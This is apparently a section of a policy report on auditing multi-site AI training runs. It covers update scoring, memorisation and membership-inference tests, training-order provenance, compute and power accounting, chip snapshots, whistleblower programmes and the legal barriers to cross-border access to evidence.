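The main score measures whether an update helps. The validator takes the shared weights $\theta$, applies a small multiple $\beta$ of contributor $i$'s update, and compares the loss on a batch $D$ before and after:

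$$S_i(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\,\Delta_i,\ D).$$

The validator measures how much a contributor's update lowers the model's loss on a batch from the contributor's assigned data and on a random batch from elsewhere. Suppose the loss falls from 2.310 to 2.301 on the assigned batch and from 2.300 to 2.294 on the random one. The larger improvement on the assigned batch, 0.009 compared with 0.006, suggests that the contributor trained on its assignment. In Covenant-72B, a contributor whose update helped more with the random data received a negative score. This makes it harder to copy another contributor's update or to register twice and submit the same work under both names. Single scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator also keeps a long-term ranking of contributors.

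Quicker checks cover more contributors. The validator penalises updates that are missing, late or in the wrong format. In the earlier run, contributors also sent two values from each of the model's weight tables, which the validator compared with its own copy to find anyone training from an outdated version. This comparison can reveal that a site started a round from the wrong weights by mistake, but a dishonest site could download the right version, copy the values from it and train from another.

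Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's validator scored some of the contributors on a small part of the data, but they don't report what share of the updates it scored. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator scored five contributors and merged 15 updates per round, so at least two-thirds of the merged updates had no loss score from that round.

The number of updates that failed a check is also unknown. The organisers kept spare contributors and merged at most 20 updates per round. An average of 24.4 were submitted per round, so that limit alone would have excluded at least 4.4 of the 7.5 that weren't merged, regardless of quality.

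### A useful update may come from other data

Gauntlet rewards useful work, even when it differs from the work in the record. Lidin and colleagues let contributors process more data or adjust their settings, to encourage competition. The model initially improved faster than a conventional run with the standard amount of data, which suggests that some contributors did so. The organisers could only estimate the total data processed, at 100 to 200 billion tokens. An auditor may therefore treat an unusually good score as a possible sign that a site departed from its declared procedure.

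The comparison with other data also can't show that a site used nothing else. If C trained on its declared texts and added 5 per cent from another source, its update would still favour the declared texts. More generally, according to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), carefully chosen training examples can make a step approximate a given gradient, so two different batches can produce nearly the same update.

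Scoring an update takes little computation, so a consortium could score all 3,000, but it may not have the data. Covenant-72B's texts were in shared storage, whereas C's would stay on its premises. C would have to release a random sample or let the auditor run the test on site, perhaps in a sealed cluster. The test also requires the validator and the contributor to start from the same model. When Lidin and colleagues let contributors' models differ slightly from the validator's, they found it hard to tell whether a difference in scores came from the updates or from the models. With eager updates, every site has its own copy of the model, so the validator would have to score each update against the copy at the site that produced it.

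### Size, similarity and robust averaging

A size test compares the lengths of the updates. In the earlier example with a single weight, the three updates were 0.10, 0.06 and −0.05, and the merge moved the weight from 1.00 to 0.942. If C multiplied its update by ten, to −0.50, the weight would rise to 1.032 instead of falling. If the coordinator first shortened any longer update to the median length, C's would shrink to −0.10 and the weight would fall to 0.952. Covenant-72B scaled updates by their median length for this reason.

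A similarity test compares the directions of two updates. Nearly identical directions suggest copying, because updates that honest parties compute from different data can point in nearly unrelated directions. For the same reason, an unusual direction is weak evidence of cheating.

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with one that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median of each weight's updates. With C's inflated update, the median is 0.06, so C has no more influence than any other outlier. But a median of three fails if two parties cheat together, and it can suppress the updates of an honest party whose data differ from the others'. Lidin and colleagues could equalise the lengths of updates because they assumed that everyone drew from the same pool of text, which isn't true of a hospital group and a publisher.

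These methods protect the model, and the first two can point an auditor to rounds worth examining. They reveal very little about the data, because C can train on undeclared texts and still send an update of ordinary length. They also require access to individual updates. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) notes that verification can conflict with privacy. If the parties mask their updates so that the coordinator learns only the sum, the coordinator can't test each update separately.

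### Testing what the model has just memorised

Immediately after training on a text, a model usually predicts it a little better than comparable texts it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues use this to test a record at much lower cost than repeating the training. They measure memorisation of a text $d$ by weights $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out texts} - L(d, W),$$

and look at how much it rises between two checkpoints. In an honest record, it rises most for the texts listed between those checkpoints. In a made-up series of checkpoints that moves evenly towards a finished model, this pattern is missing. A forger could restore it by briefly training each false checkpoint on the listed texts, but this would move the weights further and might show up as an unusually large change.

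The same measure can reveal texts that a party listed but didn't use. The auditor finds the level below which the lowest 10 per cent of held-out texts fall, and counts how many listed texts fall below it too. If the site left out a share $\kappa$ of its listed texts, those texts should behave like held-out ones, so

$$\kappa \le \frac{\text{share of listed texts below the level}}{\text{share of held-out texts below the level}}.$$

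If 1 per cent of C's listed texts fall below the level, C left at most about a tenth of them out of training. If 5 per cent do, it may have left out as much as half. These are upper limits, so a high value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an omission. Choi and colleagues tested omissions of 5, 50 and 95 per cent in their small GPT-2 model. Using 1 per cent of the texts, their test consistently distinguished stretches of training with no omissions from those missing even 5 per cent.

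The memorisation test missed the secret additions that Choi and colleagues had exposed by repeating the training, because an auditor can't test texts it doesn't know about. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when the steps are small.

In a shared run, the auditor can often do this without any checkpoint from the site. Subtracting C's update from version 411 gives C's weights at the end of round 412, apart from rounding. The auditor then needs only a sample of C's texts, such as 1% of the round, or 40 million tokens. Testing the sample on the weights from before and after the round takes about 11 hours on an H100, while repeating the round would take 1,700. This works less well if the site compresses its updates heavily, as in Covenant-72B, or blends in a new version partway through the round.

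### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Auditors use membership inference to test whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. Strong methods use reference models, which the auditor trains with and without the text to measure how much difference the text makes. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the best known of these methods, LiRA, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They also argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they identify while wrongly flagging at most about one in 1,000 other texts.

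*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using 128 reference models for each test. Its main measure was the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text, which would be 0.5 for guessing. When models made one pass through the data, as is common for large models, this probability stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the probability from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that came late in training were generally easier to detect.

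For the worked example, 128 reference models of the same size would cost about \$2.2 billion. Even then, the test would probably provide little evidence about any one text.

False alarms are a further problem when few of the tested texts were in the training data. If a test finds 5 per cent of training texts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, then among a million texts, of which 1,000 were in the data, it would flag 50 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that a positive result becomes much less reliable under realistic conditions if the model doesn't overfit, and recommends using the scores for ranking. An auditor could use the ranking to decide which texts to ask a party about. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to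 limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged texts. This method can be added to existing tests, but it doesn't add to the information a weak test uses.

### Traces of the order of training

An auditor can get much stronger evidence by testing a whole dataset at once. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the tendency of models to better remember texts they saw later in training. They measure how well a model predicts a sample of texts from a training run, and check whether it tends to predict the later ones better. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model should show this pattern only by chance, so an auditor can calculate the exact probability of a false positive.

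"Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference" reports tests on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The tests checked whether each model's behavior matched the order of the original model's training data. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million. In one model with 7 billion parameters, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training. The tests also revealed a probable error in a published record, because a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, supposedly trained on a dataset without duplicates, matched the order of the version with duplicates.

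This could help an auditor check two claims. If the parties say they started from an existing model, the final model should show traces of that model's training order. The auditor can also test each site's declared data order separately. Both tests require that the order was fixed at random before training. Otherwise, C could sort its texts by how well the finished model predicts them and present the result as its training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest testing only the data that a developer is willing to disclose, so C wouldn't have to reveal everything.

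*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that a model can also retain traces of the order in which it learned its training data. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier needs examples whose order is already known, and it may not work on a full pre-training run. It might eventually help to show whether a party added a dataset late, but data from three sites that train at the same time would look equally recent.

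### What merging does to the evidence

The tests by Choi, Hayes, Kuditipudi and Krasheninnikov and their colleagues used models trained in the usual way, without merges between sites. Kuditipudi and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of such merges, because their sample included models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. But those versions all came from the same base model and would have carried the same trace, so averaging probably left it intact, whereas a merge between A, B and C combines three different traces.

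With a merge weight of 0.2, no momentum and a step size of one, a fifth of C's update reaches the shared model. If memorisation shrinks in proportion, the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many texts for the same confidence, because random error falls only with the square root of the number of texts. Memorisation could shrink by more or less than this, and later rounds will weaken it further.

When testing for a whole dataset, the auditor may be able to afford enough extra texts to detect a correlation weakened by merging. Suppose the correlation between C's data order and the model's predictions would be 0.01 without merging, and a million texts of 64 tokens would be enough to establish it beyond doubt. If merging reduced the correlation to 0.002, the auditor would need 25 million texts, which would take about 225 hours on an H100 and cost \$450. When testing for a single text, the auditor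 can't enlarge the sample. The auditor should therefore test C's own weights, reconstructed from its updates, whenever the consortium has kept those updates.

| Test | Claim it supports | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assigned and other data | Data: the site used its declared texts | Moderate over many rounds, weak for one |
| Comparison of a few weights | Starting weights of a round | Good against mistakes, weak against deception |
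| Size and similarity | Procedure: no inflated or copied updates | Weak |
| Memorisation between versions | Data and computation: the site didn't skip much of its declared training | Good in small models, untested after merging |
| Membership inference | Data: a particular text was used | Weak after one pass |
| Training order | Data and, for an existing model, starting weights | Strong for whole datasets, untested after merging |

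None of these tests can prove that the declared training history is complete, though they can sometimes show that it isn't, if the auditor already suspects that a particular text or dataset was left out and finds evidence that it was used.

### Can a party contest the result?

Suppose an auditor concludes that C trained on a newspaper archive missing from its record, and C denies it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that C would have a good defence. To show that a false accusation is unlikely, the auditor has to know how the model would have behaved without the archive, and retraining the model to find out would be too expensive. The auditor can't rely on comparing the archive with newer articles, because they differ in subject and date. Unpublished drafts aren't a safe comparison either, since other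 websites may have quoted the published versions and the model may have learned from those quotations.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) add in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flag texts that merely resemble training texts. C could discredit the auditor's finding by demonstrating this to a judge.

The objection is weaker when the auditor is checking declared data. If the parties hold out a random part of each dataset before training, as Choi and colleagues suggest, the held-out texts differ from the training texts only by chance. No such sample exists for an archive that C secretly used, so membership evidence is better at confirming a record than at proving that a party left something out.

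Zhang and colleagues do accept some evidence of undeclared data. The newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publication. If the model assigns the real number a higher probability than nearly all the alternatives, the auditor can calculate the chance of a false accusation. If the real number ranks in the top 1,000 of a billion possible numbers, that chance is at most one in a million. Hidden statistical patterns in the text, called watermarks, work in a similar way. It would also be convincing if the model reproduced a long passage word for word. However, the numbers and watermarks must be added before training, and merging might weaken their trace too.

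C could also produce a false training log that leaves out the disputed text. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes a method that replaces each batch containing the text with another that has almost the same gradient. The method worked for at least 98.8 per cent of images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8 per cent in a set of small photographs, but not for very unusual images.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that these substitutes don't match closely enough. The substitutes' errors are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so a verifier who repeats the step will notice them. The argument is convincing, but the check requires repeating some of C's training, which C may have refused to allow. An auditor should give C's log little weight until C lets somebody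 repeat the disputed steps, if necessary inside a sealed cluster on C's premises.

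## Looking for training that no party declared

An auditor can find wrong entries in the record by repeating a round of training or testing an update, but unrecorded training has no entry to check. To find it, the auditor has to compare the record with outside evidence, such as chip counts, electricity readings, purchase records and what employees know.

Undeclared training may have happened before the declared start, if the supposedly random starting weights came from an earlier run, or after the last merge. It may also have happened between merges at a named site, for example if B trained a second copy of the model on spare chips and mixed the result into its update, or at a site nobody named.

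### The start and the end

If the parties say they started from random weights, the auditor regenerates the weights from the recorded seed and compares their hash with that of version 0. This works because nobody could fit the results of earlier training into such a short seed. A 32-byte seed has 256 bits, while 100 billion weights at four bytes each have 3.2 trillion bits.

If the parties started from an existing model, the auditor compares version 0 with the file the model's developer published. A match shows which model they used, but without a record of that model's training, the audit can only cover the training since version 0.

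At the other end, the auditor hashes the released weights and compares the hash with that of version 1,000. If the parties converted the weights to another format, the auditor repeats the conversion, which needs no AI chips, and compares again. Developers usually train a model further before release, for example to follow instructions, and one party may do this alone. That stage needs its own record, from version 1,000 to the released file.

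Even a matching file doesn't rule out undeclared training, because a company can put later training into an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software loads alongside the model, and leave the main file unchanged. The auditor therefore has to hash everything the host loads. If customers can only reach the model through the host's servers, someone has to do this on those servers, preferably without warning the host first.

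### Accounting for a site's chips

An auditor can look for undeclared training at a named site by estimating how much computation the site's chips did and subtracting the declared work. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The site passes if too few chip-hours remain for a violation, to use the terms of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Site A declared $6.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP. If each chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second (the earlier figure, rounded up), then over 100 days, or $8.64\times10^6$ seconds, A needs

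$$\frac{6.0\times10^{24}}{4\times10^{14} \times 8.64\times10^{6}} \approx 1{,}740\ \text{chips}.$$

Suppose an inspector finds that 1,900 chips were running the whole time. The 160 extra chips could have done

$$160 \times 4\times10^{14} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 5.5\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is more than the whole training of Covenant-72B. There may be a good explanation, such as model evaluations or work for another customer, but A has to produce it. Even if the number of chips is right, a 2 per cent error in metering A's total computation leaves $1.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP in doubt.

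These amounts are large compared with what fine-tuning needs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban fine-tuning above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Many useful fine-tuning runs use far less compute than that.

| | FLOP | Tokens, for the 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 160 extra chips for 100 days | $5.5\times10^{23}$ | 920 billion |
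| A 2 per cent metering error | $1.2\times10^{23}$ | 200 billion |
| Fine-tuning limit in the draft agreement | $1.0\times10^{23}$ | 170 billion |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | $6.0\times10^{20}$ | 1 billion |

Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would occupy A's 1,740 chips for about 14 minutes. Compute accounting can therefore expose a hidden run that uses as much compute as training a small model from scratch, but it can't rule out a fine-tuning run that changes how the model behaves.

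Converting chip-hours into FLOP introduces more error than metering does, because the auditor has to know how efficiently the site used its chips. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 per cent of peak speed to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, and say around 50 per cent is common for training. If A declared 40 per cent but achieved 50, it could have done another $1.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP on the same chips. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that every site trains about as efficiently as it could. Some honest but inefficient sites would then fail the check, so they propose offering those sites technical help.

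An auditor who is already repeating some of A's rounds can time them. If A logged 17.3 seconds per local step and the same step takes 14 on the same hardware, A's chips may have been free for almost a fifth of the time. Repeating the rounds also shows how much recomputation the training code does. Without that check, A could claim that its chips executed $9.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP for $6.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP of useful training, attribute the difference to recomputation, and use it for something else.

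Sites that train a model together wait for one another, which gives them another innocent reason for unused capacity. If A's chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time, as in Google's test, A would need about 2,070 of them, and those chips could do another $1.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP in their idle time. Sites that keep training while they wait have less idle time to explain.

When a party rents its chips from a cloud provider outside the consortium, the bill gives a second count of the chip-hours used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers estimate each customer's computation with the hardware formula given earlier and check the total against the hours billed. A's 1,740 chips should be billed for about 4.2 million chip-hours. If A had used 1,900 chips, the bill would show about 4.6 million.

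The auditor should set one allowance for the whole run rather than one for each site. A 2 per cent error at all three sites adds up to $2.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, and parties working together to hide training could each stay within a per-site allowance.

### What electricity readings add

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. At that rate, A's 1,740 chips would use about 5.4 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, and another 160 would add half a gigawatt-hour. An electricity bill can therefore support or contradict a chip count, although cooling and other equipment make the comparison less precise.

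Estimating computation from power is much harder, because the same power can support very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computation that power readings can't rule out, as a share of the declared machines' capacity. On NVIDIA A100 chips, this was 116 per cent in the worst case, so the readings ruled out practically nothing. An operator deliberately concealing work could hide at least 41 per cent. Under the strictest conditions, which included repeating the declared work in the observed operating state, the share fell to 5.9 per cent. For site A, that would still be at least $3.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

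Readings are more useful if the chips shouldn't be training at all. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learned what a chip's electric current looks like when the chip is idle or answering users. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of time windows with training, including training that the operator tried to disguise in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it can fail without warning if the operator trains a model while the monitor is learning what normal work looks like.

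A power meter for a whole building can also detect training, at least in simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only one of eight evasion strategies worked. Its strongest version escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small tests, the strategy required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

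These monitors could watch A's chips during declared idle time, or between the last merge and the release. They would help much less during A's 500 local steps, when the auditor would have to distinguish declared from undeclared training.

### Snapshots of the weights on the chips

Shavit proposes that chips keep evidence of what they trained. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and hash the copy. The copy would stay at the site, and the hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because operators who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

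An inspector later visits a random sample of chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the site has to supply the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them. If A had secretly trained a second copy of the model, it could not explain a snapshot of that copy without disclosing the training. The rule about short seeds prevents A from passing the snapshot off as the random starting weights of a new run.

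If a share $q$ of the site's chips took part in undeclared training for $T$ days, and each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day, the inspector has a probability $p$ of finding at least one incriminating snapshot after inspecting

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1 - q\,(1-e^{-fT})\right)}$$

chips. This is a simplified form of Shavit's formula, for a single inspection at the end. With 160 of A's 1,900 chips training in secret for 100 days and one snapshot every ten days, 35 inspections give a 95 per cent chance.

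The 14-minute fine-tuning run would probably go undetected. A's chips would save only one or two snapshots on average in that time, and a sample of 35 chips would have about a 3 per cent chance of including one that saved a snapshot. If the chips sent every hash to a trusted server, the chance of having at least one hash from the run would rise to about 80 per cent, and inspectors would visit mainly to look for tampering.

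Shavit also considers the case where several owners each contribute a small share of their chips to one run. An inspector who examined only one owner might find nothing, so Shavit suggests treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips. With ten million H100s in use, catching a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP within 30 days, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 77,000 chip inspections a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require 77 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, would take 2.4 million inspections a year.

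A consortium could not simply adopt this 2023 proposal. The built-in software would have to recognise which part of the memory holds weights, and chip makers would have to support the software. Shavit notes that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Many chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell that work apart from training.

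### Finding a site nobody named

If a fourth site took part in the run, its work had to enter the shared model. Recomputing the merges would expose any separate update from that site, and repeating C's rounds might show that C was presenting the site's work as its own. But a party could also copy version 1,000 after the last merge and train it at an undeclared site. To find such a site, an auditor needs to know where the parties' chips are.

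The simplest check is an inventory. The auditor adds up a party's purchases and rentals, subtracts sales and failed chips, and checks the total against the serial numbers of the chips on site. Suppose A bought 2,000 chips, 60 failed, and inspectors find 1,900. The missing 40 could have done about $1.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 100 days. The auditor also needs the suppliers' delivery records, because A could leave a whole shipment out of its own books. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits and records from the makers of other specialised data-centre equipment.

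An inventory misses any chips whose owners are not listed. Shavit proposes a directory that follows each chip from the factory to its final owner and holds the last known holder responsible if the chip disappears. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the required kind, so counting new chips seemed feasible. Older chips are harder to account for. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them.

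Looking for the buildings is unlikely to uncover a run like the worked example. Its three sites together have about 3,470 chips and would draw 4.5 megawatts before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and warns that smaller ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Kryś and colleagues also list lower detectability among the risks of distributed training. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain.

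### Employees and short-notice inspections

Employees may know about training that left no trace in the record. Baker and colleagues list who might know about each kind of violation. If a known site did undeclared work, its engineers, managers and cluster operators could have noticed. If no party had named the site, builders, security guards, purchasing staff and suppliers could have noticed too.

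They recommend more than a telephone hotline, because an employer could monitor its employees' communications. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The employees could read the parts of the declaration about their own work there, on a closely supervised computer. An engineer who knew that B had made 600 local steps in a round would see that the record gave 500.

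Relying on witnesses to reveal undeclared training works better for large projects than for small ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's report on Gemini names 1,254, but a short fine-tuning run may need only a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues also expect that automating AI research could reduce the number of potential witnesses.

Inspectors can arrive at short notice, at random or because of a specific suspicion. They would count the chips and compare serial numbers with the inventory. They should also look for power cables and generators that bypass the meters, and for rooms missing from the building plans. They should visit at least once after the last merge, since the chips are then free for other work.

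### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group these and other methods into six layers, each of which could eventually be enough to verify compliance by itself. They distinguish undeclared work in known data centres from work in data centres or on scattered chips that nobody declared. Any training missing from the record falls into one of these two categories, whether it took place before the start, during the run or after the last merge.

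| Layer | Undeclared work at a known site | An unnamed site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of the work each chip did | Chips that refuse unapproved work | Suppliers one can't trust; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic that matches no declared work | Sealed servers that refuse unapproved work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
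| Power meters and similar sensors | Readings compared with declared work | Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from site staff | Reports from builders and suppliers too | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Inconsistent answers | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

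(The methods for finding unnamed sites in the second and third rows are interchangeable.)

The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons and evading one can create witnesses for another. For example, someone who replaces a power meter may need help from a technician, who could later report it. But a cheating party will choose the weakest point, so several good checks at A don't compensate for having none at C.

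A consortium may also fall outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues designed it for training runs that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they count chips in several places as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. The three sites in the worked example have enough chips together, but B would have only about 1,040 and C about 690. To cover such a consortium, the rules would need to add up the chips of everyone who trains the same model.

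### How likely is a large hidden run?

Rahman estimates that sites too small for registration under existing or proposed rules could together train a model past the computation thresholds now in force. He also assesses six ways to prevent this, separately for evaders that are states and those that are not:

| Measure | Effect on other evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Does Rahman recommend it? |
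|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry is especially useful against training spread across many small sites, because such training is less efficient and so needs more chips. But a registry helps only if it covers enough of the world's chips, and those already in use may not support location checks. Existing proposals define a cluster by its speed alone, although memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more memory or more speed than 16 H100s, and he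 estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of evading a $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold by roughly half.

More sites also mean more employees who could report the run, but one country's reporting programme can't easily reach people working for another government. Inspectors may find evidence at one site that exposes the others. Rahman advises them to coordinate their visits to suspected sites, because newer training methods can continue when a site drops out. He also suggests ordinary investigation of finances and purchases.

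He rejects limits on internet speed because there are too many customers to police and a strict limit would harm everybody. Monitoring traffic would reveal little, since most of it is encrypted and the volumes might not be unusual.

Rahman's efficiency estimates extend well beyond what anyone has tested. He fitted the main ones to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by factors of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact values very uncertain above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

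Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They told Transformer (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing. Hidden sites would also need conspicuous new fibre links.

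The argument about fibre is weaker now that Covenant-72B's contributors have trained it over ordinary internet connections. The argument about money and chips still seems strong, and Rahman himself says the extra cost currently makes evasion unattractive. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where he works, concludes that undeclared training is highly unlikely to stay secret if inspections are combined with the other methods, but it assumes an international agreement that gives inspectors far more power than they have today.

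Reinforcement learning could make hidden training easier, because the chips need to exchange updates less often. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was still highly uncertain.

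## Conducting one audit across several jurisdictions

No international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter all three sites in the worked example. An auditor has to piece together access from what regulators can demand, what the parties have promised one another by contract, and what each country allows to leave its borders.

### What regulators can demand, and from whom

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate with its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's three powers as escalating steps. The Commission can request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (*Article 91*, European Commission edition). If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model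 itself or appoint independent experts to do so (*Article 92*, Future of Life Institute edition). Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*, European Commission edition).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may order for an evaluation. These include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The list doesn't mention training sites, training data or checkpoints. But it is open-ended, and Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess compliance, so the Commission could probably ask for training records.

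All of these powers apply to the provider, which is usually the coordinator. The coordinator therefore risks a fine for an incomplete answer about data that only C has seen. The right to employee-level access doesn't help, because the coordinator's employees can't open C's checkpoints.

The Commission reaches a provider outside the EU through a representative, whom the provider must appoint in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, explains that the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first binding requests in late August 2026, some of them to more than 30 companies that hadn't published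 detailed summaries of their training content. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, requires frontier developers with more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually from 2028. The state's Attorney General can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. California and New York have no such requirement.

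The Illinois audit tests whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, according to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant without establishing what data the model was trained on. AI companies' September 2026 accord with the White House is voluntary, so it gives an auditor no right to evidence that a party wants to keep private.

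### What can stop evidence at a border

Much of the evidence is easy to share, because the site and merge records are small and C's updates already left its country during training. C's texts, checkpoints, settings and staff are harder to make available.

Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending any personal data in A's texts outside the EU. A can send it if, for example, the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate (Article 45) or the parties use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses (Article 46). An order from a foreign court or authority is not enough by itself unless it is based on an international agreement (Article 48). So if A's texts include patient records, an American regulator can't obtain them simply by ordering A to hand them over.

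Under section 734.13 of the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, so a German auditor might need a licence to read B's training code in B's own office. This depends on whether the code is on the control list, which B should check before training starts.

State security law may be harder to work around. If C were in China, for example, Article 36 of the Data Security Law would forbid it from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. A private auditor isn't such a body, but the Chinese government might object if the auditor planned to pass its findings to one.

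Trade secrecy differs from these barriers because C can waive it for its own secrets. To limit the risk, C could show its settings to named experts who may report their findings to A and B but not the settings themselves. The Commission's procedure for fining providers is similar in that the Commission must protect business secrets in its files but can let a provider's named outside lawyers and technical experts, though not its employees, read unredacted documents under strict terms.

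### Three ways to organise the audit

The simplest arrangement is to give a lead auditor a contractual right to enter every site, so that the same people apply the same tests everywhere and are responsible for the whole result. This could work well if all three countries are on good terms, but a contract can't authorise an export that the law forbids. The auditor must also be independent of everyone involved. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers the expert's contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. In a shared run, the same check should cover the coordinator and all three parties.

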